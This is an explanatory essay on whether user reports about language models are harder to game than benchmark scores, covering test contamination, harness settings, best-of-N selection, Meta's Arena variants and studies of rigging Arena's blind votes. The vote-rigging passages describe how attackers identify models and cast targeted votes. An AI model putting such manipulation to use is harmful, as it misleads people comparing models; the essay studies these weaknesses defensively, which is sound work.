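# Are user reports of AI model quality harder to game than benchmark scores, and do karma and account age make them more reliable?

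## Three kinds of evidence about a model, and what "harder to game" means

People choosing between large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have roughly three kinds of public evidence: scores on standard tests, tallies of blind votes, and what other users write about the models on Reddit, Hacker News, X and similar sites. Many people who no longer believe the test scores rely on user reports instead. They reason that a company can train a model to pass a test, but would find it much harder to fool a crowd of strangers with real work to do. Some of those strangers may be paid for what they write, so readers also look for signs that a poster is genuine, most often the account's age and its karma (roughly, the approval its posts have collected).

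Whether the reasoning holds depends on how hard a kind of evidence is to fake and how accurate it is when nobody is faking it. These two properties are easy to confuse.

### One release, seen three ways

Suppose a laboratory releases a model called Heron and announces that it writes software better than any rival.

Most people first learn about Heron from a chart of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems with automatic checks on whether the code works. Outside researchers often write the problems, but the lab picks which benchmarks go on the chart, usually runs them itself, and profits from a high score. A program scores the answers, and hardly anyone who looks at the chart reads them. The questions or their answers may also have been in Heron's training text, in which case the score partly measures memory. Researchers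 call this contamination, and it can happen without the lab noticing.

Heron also appears on Arena, a public website (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) where visitors compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how these blind votes work. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad). The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

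The site's operators rank models by estimating a strength for each one from the votes. They began with Elo, the chess rating that is updated after each game, and in December 2023 LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave steadier ratings. In that model, a voter prefers model i to model j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)), where βᵢ and βⱼ are the two models' strengths. The operators choose the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. If voters prefer Heron to a rival 60% of the time, the gap in β is about 0.41, or about 70 points on a chess-style scale.

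So on Arena the visitor sets the test, reads the raw answers and judges them, while people who only consult the leaderboard see a number. The lab gains from a high rank, and the visitor gets free use of the models. Anastasios Angelopoulos, one of Arena's leads, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *In the Arena* that people came for that free use. He said, "We represent the people that come and vote," and described those who stayed to vote as enthusiasts more than a cross-section of the public.

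User reports are free-form public statements by users about how well a model worked for them. For example, a programmer writes on Reddit that Heron found a bug her old model had missed for two days, and somebody replies that it deleted his tests. Most user reports come from vibe-testing, which means trying one's own prompts on a model and judging the answers informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026) surveyed users about vibe-testing and define it by two choices that each user makes personally, what to test and how to judge the result. These choices vary widely. The software engineer Sean Goedecke mentions the blogger Simon Willison, who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, people who post pairs of Minecraft buildings by two models, and the many who rely on "pure vibes", a feeling they get from using a model for a while.

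In a user report, the user sets the task, reads the answer and judges whether it was any good. Unlike an Arena voter, she knows throughout which model she is using. Her readers get a description of what happened, and perhaps a pasted excerpt. Much of the appeal of such reports is that a user ordinarily earns nothing by praising a model such as Heron, but her readers cannot check that this is true of her, or even that she has used Heron.

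### From comments to what a reader sees

Few people read every comment about a popular model, so the order in which a forum shows them affects which ones get read. Reddit consists of many separate forums, called subreddits, whose members can vote any post or comment up or down. *What Is Reddit?* explains that the site ranks posts by both score and freshness, so of two posts with a score of 8, one from half an hour ago appears above one from an hour ago. Comments under a post are sorted separately. The simplest order, "top", puts the highest score first, which favours early comments because they collect votes before later ones exist. Reddit introduced a different order, "best", in 2009, and *New best comment sorting system*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives this advantage for early comments as the reason.

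"Best" ranks comments by a cautious estimate of the share of voters who approve, instead of by score. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the cartoonist Randall Munroe's explanation. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes has a perfect record but stays near the bottom because there is so little data, while a comment with ten upvotes and one downvote can beat one with forty upvotes and twenty downvotes. The estimate is the low end of a Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion. At 95% confidence, it is 0.21 for the single upvote, 0.62 for ten against one and 0.54 for forty against twenty. "Top" would reverse the order of the last two, since their net scores are 9 and 20.

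The same formula gives 0.57 to a comment with five upvotes and no downvotes, so five friendly votes are enough to lift a new comment above one that sixty people have voted on. The change also didn't fully remove the advantage of being early, according to Single Lunch's blog post *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019). Reddit may have changed the method since then. Under any method, though, a vote records approval, and people can vote on a comment about Heron without having tried it.

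Votes also count towards karma, a site's running total of the net approval an account's posts and comments have received. Android Authority quotes Reddit's help page, which calls karma "only an approximate reflection of your upvotes", and adds that awards from other users now count too. Karma combines everything an account has done on the site, so a well-liked joke about cats and a careful test of Heron go into the same number.

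Account age is the time since an account was registered, which may be longer than its current owner has had it, because accounts can change owners. An aged account is one registered long before its use and then sold, often with an ordinary posting history. Buyers typically want a fake account, which poses as an independent person while its operator controls many others or posts for pay. Astroturfing is coordinated or paid posting that imitates the opinion of unconnected people.

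### Goodhart's law

The kind of gaming that matters for Heron is raising a model's apparent quality without a matching rise in its usefulness. Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for why people do this, and for why the evidence can become unreliable even when they don't quite intend it. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the familiar version: once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The idea is much older than language models. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) cites Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy and Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

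The slogan covers several different mechanisms. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a list by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four, and all of them could happen to Heron:

- Regressional: a score is never quite the same thing as usefulness, so a lab that keeps whichever version of Heron scores highest is partly keeping the luckiest one.
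- Extremal: the link between score and usefulness changes at the extremes. Fuller explanations may help users up to a point, and a lab that trains for ever longer answers goes past it.
- Causal: good programmers do well on programming tests, but it does not follow that drilling Heron on the tests will make it a good programmer.
- Adversarial: somebody sets out to exploit the measure.

Only the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law requires anyone to act in bad faith, and the law isn't limited to formal tests. If a lab's sales start to depend on what Reddit users think of Heron, their opinion becomes a target too. So a forum's reliability when no company was watching it is rather weak evidence that it has been reliable since.

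### What "harder to game" means

People say that one kind of evidence is harder to game than another without saying how they measure it. The obvious measure is cost, including money, staff time, and the expected damage from getting caught. The resistance of a signal s to gaming, written R(s, Δ), is the least someone would have to spend manipulating s alone to move a reader's belief by Δ, with the model's usefulness held fixed. For example, if a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Heron is better at programming than its main rival, the signal's resistance is the minimum cost of raising that to 70%. Usefulness is held fixed because a lab can always raise Heron's scores by making Heron better.

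How hard a signal is to game depends on who is trying to game it and on the size of the shift they want, Δ. A lab can retrain its own model, which makes some kinds of gaming easy. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview excerpted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of its Llama 4 model to place near the top of Arena. A fan of Heron, or a rival company, can't change Heron's weights but can write comments about it. Nudging a reader with a handful of planted comments is easier than overturning what several hundred real users are saying, so one signal could be easier to game than another for small shifts and harder for large ones.

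Under this definition, a signal that everybody ignores is the hardest of all to game, because no amount of money spent on forums will sway a reader who pays no attention to them. I think we should accept this result, since it describes such a signal accurately even if it looks like a defect at first, and stop treating resistance to gaming as a reason for trust by itself.

A signal's accuracy, meaning how closely it follows usefulness when everybody is honest, is separate from how hard it is to game. Suppose a colleague tries one prompt on Heron and one on its rival and tells you which she preferred. To game her report, the lab would have to find her and win her over, which is far more effort than one reader's opinion is worth. Yet if Heron is the better model on 60% of her tasks, her single trial will favor the wrong model 40% of the time. A well-made programming test of several hundred problems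 might rank models very well if their makers never trained on it. But if the answers are posted online, a lab can game the test by adding them to its training data.

### Where the claim came from

People have trusted community opinion as an alternative to benchmarks since at least the spring of 2023, when students at Berkeley had trained an open chatbot but could not show that it was better than anybody else's. Wei-Lin Chiang told Latent Space that they put models side by side, hid the names and let visitors vote, "so the community decides which one is better, not us". These contests were "anonymous, randomized battles", according to Arena's launch post. Chiang favored votes because many requests to a chatbot, such as help writing an email, have no correct answer to score against. Angelopoulos added that people writing a fixed test cannot label in advance everything a new model might write.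 He also denied that Arena was better than all other benchmarks, and said it measured "a different kind of performance".

The idea caught on quickly. On 15 December 2023 the newsletter AI News' *Mixtral-Instruct beats Gemini Pro (and matches GPT3.5)* (2023) credited a "shoutout" from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, with bringing in enough votes to rank two new models. Earlier that month, LMSYS had reported over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. By the time Anthropic's Claude displaced GPT-4 at the top in 2024, the count had passed 477,000, and The Peak's news item *Benchmarks are the latest frontier of AI hype* said that vibes might be the only way to judge AI models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Arena filled a large niche because many people wanted to know which of the chatbots they kept hearing about was best at general requests. In July the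 journalist Benj Edwards, in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, suggested the word "vibemarking" for measuring the subjective experience of using a model, and judged Arena's votes a better guide to new models than benchmarks.

People have become more disenchanted with benchmarks since then. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy wrote of a "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks". *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with people who build products on language models. One called benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their work, although several others still used leaderboards to draw up a shortlist.

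These statements do not all support the same claim. Edwards's complaint that benchmarks fail to convey what using a model is like is about accuracy, and would stand even if no lab had ever cheated. The early enthusiasm was also mostly for blind votes, so it does not automatically extend to a Reddit thread, where everybody knows which model they are praising. Goedecke did make the point about gaming. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* he recalls once thinking that Arena was the best possible way to find the strongest model because "there's no set benchmark that can be leaked or gamed." He rejects that view in the next paragraph, which begins with "Wrong!"

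## How benchmark scores and blind votes are gamed

A laboratory can raise its benchmark score more easily than it can build a better model. Test questions can get into its training data, it can train for a test's format, it can choose settings that suit its model, and it can run many versions and publish only the best result. Often nobody intends to deceive. Arena's blind votes protect against leaked questions, because visitors keep writing new prompts. The other problems occur there too, and because anyone can vote, who votes can also skew the rankings.

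### Leaked questions and familiar formats

Model rankings can change if even a small part of a test leaks into a model's training text. Suppose an imaginary model, Heron, solves 60% of programming problems it has never seen, and its training text included a fifth of a test's problems with their answers. If Heron gets all of those right, it scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68% and overtakes a rival that scores 65% without having seen any of the problems.

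*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that test items get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. Web crawlers collect a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) with question-and-answer sets that resemble the test. Some practitioners add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard, and only this last practice is cheating. Filters that look for matching strings of words miss paraphrases that keep a problem's structure. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by which defence it defeats, so a lab that has run one filter has ruled out only some types.

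Contamination seems to have got worse recently. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models (models trained on bulk text but not yet taught to chat) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores fell a lot and the ranking changed. However, this correction is harsh because it also removes credit for questions a model could have solved without the leak. It would cut Heron's score to 48%, even though Heron would have solved 60% of the leaked problems anyway. Some of the change in ranking could come from the correction itself, which could be avoided by dropping the leaked questions for every model.

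Researchers can also write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see which models do worse. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024, comparing models' results on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems from 2021, with their results on a new set of the same kind. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set. The drop varied between models, so it can distort comparisons between them.

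A lab can raise its model's score on a multiple-choice test without leaked questions by training it on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. *EsoLang-Bench* also cites Gupta and colleagues, who changed only the order of the answer options in MMLU, an exam-style test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Accuracy fell by up to 13%. Reordering the options doesn't change the knowledge a question tests, so part of the models' scores must have come from something else. Outsiders can't easily tell training for a format from a leak. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes checking whether scores on a benchmark rise relative to scores on others after that benchmark's release, but either one could cause such a rise.

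Scores still have some value despite this gaming. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that in an ageing test, most of the remaining information is in the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked. Suppose every model now answers the same 400 of a test's 500 questions correctly, from skill or from memory. If one model scores 92% and another 89%, they look nearly tied, but the first answers 60 of the other 100 questions correctly and the second answers 45.

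### Tests that stay secret

Some benchmark makers respond by hiding the questions or replacing them. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles and games that are easy for people and have been hard for AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports record scores only on its "semi-private" and private tasks. The semi-private tasks could leak because they have to pass through AI companies' servers whenever ARC Prize tests a commercial model, a risk that the private tasks should avoid.

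Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from looking for faulty questions, and new tests are expensive. Before launching ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, ARC Prize tried its games on about 500 members of the public, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It paid $115 for a 90-minute session, so even one session each would have cost about $57,500. Tests also need replacing once the leading models all pass them, because they can no longer rank those models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The rise may be entirely honest progress.

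*EsoLang-Bench* sets problems in deliberately obscure programming languages, where a model has much less to memorise, so a lab would find it harder to game the benchmark by accident. But very few people work in those languages, so the score is a less accurate guide for a reader who wants help with an ordinary website.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

Keeping benchmark questions secret doesn't control how the tester runs the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Faisal gives both figures, but the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the 100%.

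ARC-AGI-3 consists of small unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly, the standard harness was throwing away its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game anew each time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness also discarded the oldest part of this history once it passed 175,000 characters.

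OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from move to move and, instead of deleting old history, used "compaction", which summarises the history when it grows too long. With these two settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

This isn't necessarily cheating. OpenAI says it trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The higher score reflects how useful the model is to anyone who uses the same settings. ARC Prize treats the two setups as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. In September, the foundation decided to report both results, with labels.

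The choice still matters for anyone comparing models, because respectable sources can disagree about which of two models is better at ARC-AGI-3. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, about 11 points above Astra. In the *Results* table, Astra is ahead, with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. Fable's figure there must come from a different setup, since its standard score is so much lower.

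Comparing scores from different setups is even worse, and journalists did this in September. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, and many reports compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. That is still far better than Sol's score, but more than a third of the reported gap came from the setup.

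A standard setup isn't automatically neutral either, because somebody has to choose the common settings, and they may suit one company's models better than another's. ARC Prize told The Decoder that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder's article, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, adds that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

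### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Labs also choose which results to show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 as "somewhat selected", as such charts always are, and notes that some of them include only OpenAI's own models. Readers can partly correct for this by looking up the missing tests, but it is much harder to correct for model versions that the lab tried and never mentioned.

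Suppose a lab tests N versions of Heron that are all exactly equally good. Each measured score is the true value plus some luck, and the typical size of the luck is the standard error, σ. If the luck follows a bell curve and affects each version independently, then

expected top score = true value + e(N) × σ

where e(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. A lab that tests 27 equally good versions and publishes the highest score should therefore expect to overstate its model by about two standard errors. A simpler check gives much the same picture. Any single version has a 97.7% chance of landing less than two standard errors above its true value. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 54%, so nearly half the time at least one version will beat that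 mark by luck.

On a benchmark of 500 problems, a model that solves 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so picking the best of 27 versions could raise the score by as much as 4.4 points. The actual gain would be smaller because every version faces the same problems, so their random errors are correlated. The formula fits Arena better because each version gets different visitors with different prompts. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point equals about 7 points of Arena rating, so the standard error is a little over 6 rating points and the best of 27 gains about 13.

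### Meta's private variants

Arena is the best test case for turning user opinion into a score. If user opinion were inherently hard to game, Arena should have been hard to game too.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million Arena contests. They found that some companies had been testing several unreleased versions of a model on the site at once, under false names, and could then publish the score of whichever one they released. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, and 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 over the first three months of the year, the start-up Reka had one, and the researchers found none from academic labs. (Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They disclose this, and say that a suspicion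 that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely prompted the study.)

The rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each AI model's record of wins and losses is a fair sample of how it performs. Choosing the version with the best record out of 27 breaks this assumption because the choice favors lucky records.

To show the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

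Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that can submit a model twice and hide the lower score benefits from noise on average, while a lab that submits once is as likely to be hurt by it as helped.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and also about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between the simulated variants arbitrarily, and put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is reasonable if the variants are equally good. Gains of 50 or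 100 points are possible only if the variants really differ in how often voters prefer them. Arena defended gains of this kind, saying that a good benchmark should help a lab find its best model.

That answer depends on whether voters prefer the more useful model, a question that the training experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* bears on. Companies with models on Arena can collect the prompts that visitors send them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the site's data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its gains on other tasks were limited. A higher score with little improvement elsewhere closely fits the definition of gaming.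 Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so nobody has shown that human votes would move as much. The researchers answer in part that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, although a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena prompts.

Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It promised some changes, including one for companies that test more than ten models in parallel before a release: Arena will mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model gained 13 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 fair votes would halve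 that gain. But most people look at the leaderboard in the week of the launch, when few of the new votes have arrived.

Llama 4 shows how a lab could raise its Arena rank by submitting a specially tuned model. Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it second. Meta disclosed in the fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, released some 2,000 of the contests for inspection, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd. Zuckerberg later called such tuning relatively easy and explained that the released model ranked lower because it had none.

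Blind user votes were not hard to game for a company with its own model to tune. The embarrassment was probably worse for Meta than the work involved. People compared the tuned and released versions within days, and the tuned Maverick is now the standard example of a gamed leaderboard. If Meta had released the tuned version, nobody could have accused it of switching models, and the model would have kept its place near the top whether or not it was more useful.

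### Votes cast in bad faith

Someone who cannot change a model can still try to manipulate the votes. The main protection is to hide the models' names, so that voters cannot favour a model without knowing which answer it wrote. Recognisable habits of wording weaken this protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on word counts. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers could distinguish most models' answers from those of other models with over 95% accuracy.

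They then simulated an attacker on a copy of Arena's past votes. The attacker keeps sending prompts, votes for the target model whenever it seems to be in the contest, and otherwise abstains. Moving a Gemini model that already had about 20,000 votes from second place to first took 696 more. Because the target appears in only a small share of contests, casting those votes took about 45,000 interactions with the site, or roughly 65 prompts per vote. Lifting a Claude model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 interactions.

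The main obstacle is the number of interactions required. An attacker with 50 accounts, each sending 30 prompts a day, would need a month to reach 45,000 interactions, and Arena could notice the attack at any point in that month. A later section gives the price of a handful of fake forum comments for comparison.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. The Bradley–Terry model estimates every model's strength from all the votes together, so a contest between two models also affects the estimates for others. Suppose Heron has often beaten another model, Wren. If Wren then beats a strong opponent, Wren's estimated strength rises, and so does that of every model that has beaten Wren, including Heron. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore use almost any contest to help Heron, without waiting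 for it to appear.

In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues needed only hundreds of rigged votes to improve a model's rank. In one run, they raised Phi-3-small, a minor Microsoft model, by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one. A vote in this study corresponds to what Huang and colleagues call an interaction, so the hundreds should be compared with their 45,000 interactions, not with the 696. However, the two studies had different targets. Minor models have similar ratings, and a small gain can move one past many others, so these results don't show that a few hundred votes could put a model in first place.

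Even without an attack, a few votes can decide first place. Researchers at MIT and IBM looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model, and found that removing two of about 57,000 Arena votes, or 0.003%, could be enough. They chose those two with full knowledge of all the others, which no attacker has, so the finding is weak evidence of how hard rigging would be. It does show that the top two models were practically tied. The leaderboard ranked one above the other without enough evidence, and would have done so even if every voter had been honest.

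Both research teams warned Arena in the late summer of 2024, before they published. Arena already limited how fast people could vote, screened for bots and suspicious users, and threw out votes when a model gave its name in the conversation. Working with Huang and colleagues, it set about adding logins and reCAPTCHA, the familiar test for telling people from programs. The team's analysis is that the defences raise the cost of an attack substantially. Min and colleagues also tried out several defences and concluded that Arena would need stronger ones. (Statistical methods for discounting unreliable voters come up later, with the other ways of weighting sources.)

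Arena said in the paper by Huang and colleagues that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard in this way. This is some evidence against manipulation, since Arena can see traffic patterns that outsiders can't. But the evidence is limited, because a careful attacker's votes would look like those of a person with strong preferences, and Arena would be least likely to know about the attempts that worked. Still, nobody has publicly documented a successful vote-rigging campaign there, while Meta's tuned model appeared publicly on the leaderboard. For a large lab, tuning a model to please honest voters is also easier than faking votes.

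### What honest voters reward

Honest voters choose partly on style. In August 2024 Arena's operators measured this by adding style to the ranking formula. Alongside the two models' strengths, the formula now included differences between the answers in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold type. These style terms would have been near zero if voters cared only about content and style were unrelated to content. Length mattered a good deal, and formatting somewhat less. After the adjustment, small chatty models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

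Adjusting scores for answer length may go too far in some cases, because a formula that only counts words can't distinguish a longer answer that won through padding from one that won by explaining more. Arena now uses style control anyway, which removes the simplest way for a lab to gain votes without improving its model.

Confidence is harder to deal with. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to rate answers that varied in assertiveness. The workers noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers, even after adjusting for the actual number of errors. Arena's visitors don't have to check anything either, and many vote after a quick look.

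Surge AI, Arena's loudest critic on these grounds, had its staff review 500 Arena votes. They disagreed with 52% of them, and the company complained that voters choose confident, well-formatted answers over correct ones. Surge sells human evaluation and training data to AI labs, so it stands to gain if labs lose faith in free public votes, and the 52% figure depends on its own staff's judgement of which answer was better. However, its complaint is consistent with the crowd-worker experiment. Style control can adjust for length because a program can count words, but it can't adjust for confident mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong, and many prompts have no answer key.

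## What user reports catch that tests miss

The case for user reports starts with the experience behind them. Someone who writes about a model on Reddit may have paid for it and used it for weeks on their own tasks, while a visitor to Arena often judges a single exchange.

### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Users' tasks are private. Nobody has published the programmer's half-finished code or the lawyer's draft contract, so a lab can't train on the answers as it can with a leaked benchmark.
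2. The tasks are varied, because millions of people want different things from a model.
3. The tasks change. Next month's bugs don't exist yet.
4. No developer can therefore train on all of them.
5. Users bear the cost of a bad model, in wasted afternoons and subscription fees, so they have a reason to notice its faults and none to hide them.

The conclusion is that a lab can improve what users say about its model only by making the model better.

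The argument requires users' tasks to be at least roughly private and varied. If everybody tried new models on the same twenty published prompts, user reports would amount to a benchmark with a sloppy scoring rule. Some users already come close to this, such as Simon Willison, whose prompt asking for a pelican riding a bicycle is famous enough for a lab to train on it. Readers can check a report only if its author publishes the prompt, but then the prompt is no longer private. The argument could hold even if tasks didn't change over time, because change mostly limits the damage when some of them leak.

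People who use a hosted model send their prompts to the company's servers, so their tasks aren't fully private from the lab. This matters less than it seems to, because training on a fair sample of those tasks would make the model better at what its users do, which isn't gaming.

The fact that no developer can train on all the tasks doesn't by itself show that user reports are harder to game than benchmark scores. A lab could get better reports without training on users' tasks if some general trait, such as flattery or a confident tone, makes all sorts of users think better of its model. The argument works only if users' approval depends on how much the model helped them. The reports must also come from real users, which a later section discusses.

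The premise that users suffer from a model's mistakes has more to do with whether their reports are accurate than with whether the reports can be gamed. A programmer knows when a model has wasted an afternoon, but some harms appear late or go unnoticed. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novice developers won't catch the flaws an AI model puts in their code. Those novices could sincerely write favourable reports that are wrong.

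### How people vibe-test

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 unpaid volunteers, recruited through posts on X, Reddit and similar sites, about how they vibe-test models. Nearly all had a technical background, 47% called themselves AI experts, and 92% used AI tools daily. Of the respondents, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used one that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. So these users mostly want correct answers, as benchmark makers do, but on their own tasks.

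The 86% is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it looks. The researchers recruited on the same sites where people trade impressions of models, and a sample of 51 would have a margin of error of about 10 points even if it were random. They also asked whether a mismatch had ever happened, so someone who had tried thirty models and been surprised by one would count as a yes. A yes also doesn't show whether the user or the score was right.

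The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads, and 10 blog posts or news articles. They searched for words such as "feels" and "vibes", and kept only items that named a model, described a concrete test and gave a subjective judgement. Items selected this way show what reviewers pay attention to, but not how common vibe-testing is. Benchmark scores rarely reflect some of the reviewers' criteria, such as whether a model resists instructions, asks a sensible question when the request is vague, or does as well on a second try.

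Finally, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether personal prompts and personal criteria change which model does better. They invented four users (a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer) and had a language model rewrite short Python problems from two standard benchmarks as each user might have asked them. One problem asked for a function to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. The beginner's version added that the writer was learning Python for a statistics course, and asked for simple explanations and some small experiments to try. As a control, the researchers also paraphrased the problems without adding anything personal.

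Two models then answered every version, and other language models judged the answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's own tests, it won. Otherwise the judges compared the answers on seven qualities, such as clarity, weighted by what that user cared about. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won this share of its contests with the older GPT-4o:

| Simulated user | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
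|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 9% | 8% | 94% |
| Intermediate learner | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| AI researcher | 63% | 70% | 97% |
| Advanced developer | 88% | 95% | 82% |

The likely reason is that GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers unless asked for more. The beginner wants an explanation, but a bare benchmark problem doesn't include a request for one, so the wordier model wins until someone adds that request to the prompt.

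Most of the big reversals favoured the newer or larger model, which the researchers expected to be more capable, so the experiment doesn't prove that benchmarks rank models wrongly. It is better evidence that preferences depend heavily on how people phrase their requests. A report from a user who writes long, careful prompts may therefore be a poor guide for someone who types one line.

Even that result depends on simulated users and AI judges. GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts and also helped judge its own contests. After personalisation, the simulated beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, 77% of the time. When another model wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, the figure was 40%, still far above the 4% for the original prompts but no longer a majority.

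The researchers checked the judges against six graduate students. Pairs of students agreed with each other 94% of the time on the original prompts but only 40% on the personalised ones, close to what guessing among "A", "B" and "tie" would produce. The personalised part covered just eight comparisons, and some students admitted to skimming the longest answers, so the researchers call it inconclusive, which seems fair. Nobody has therefore confirmed the most interesting result with people. The tasks were also single coding questions, which are very different from weeks of daily use.

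### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The best-documented case involving weeks of daily use is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model read, edit and run code on a programmer's computer. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually traced the complaints to three changes.

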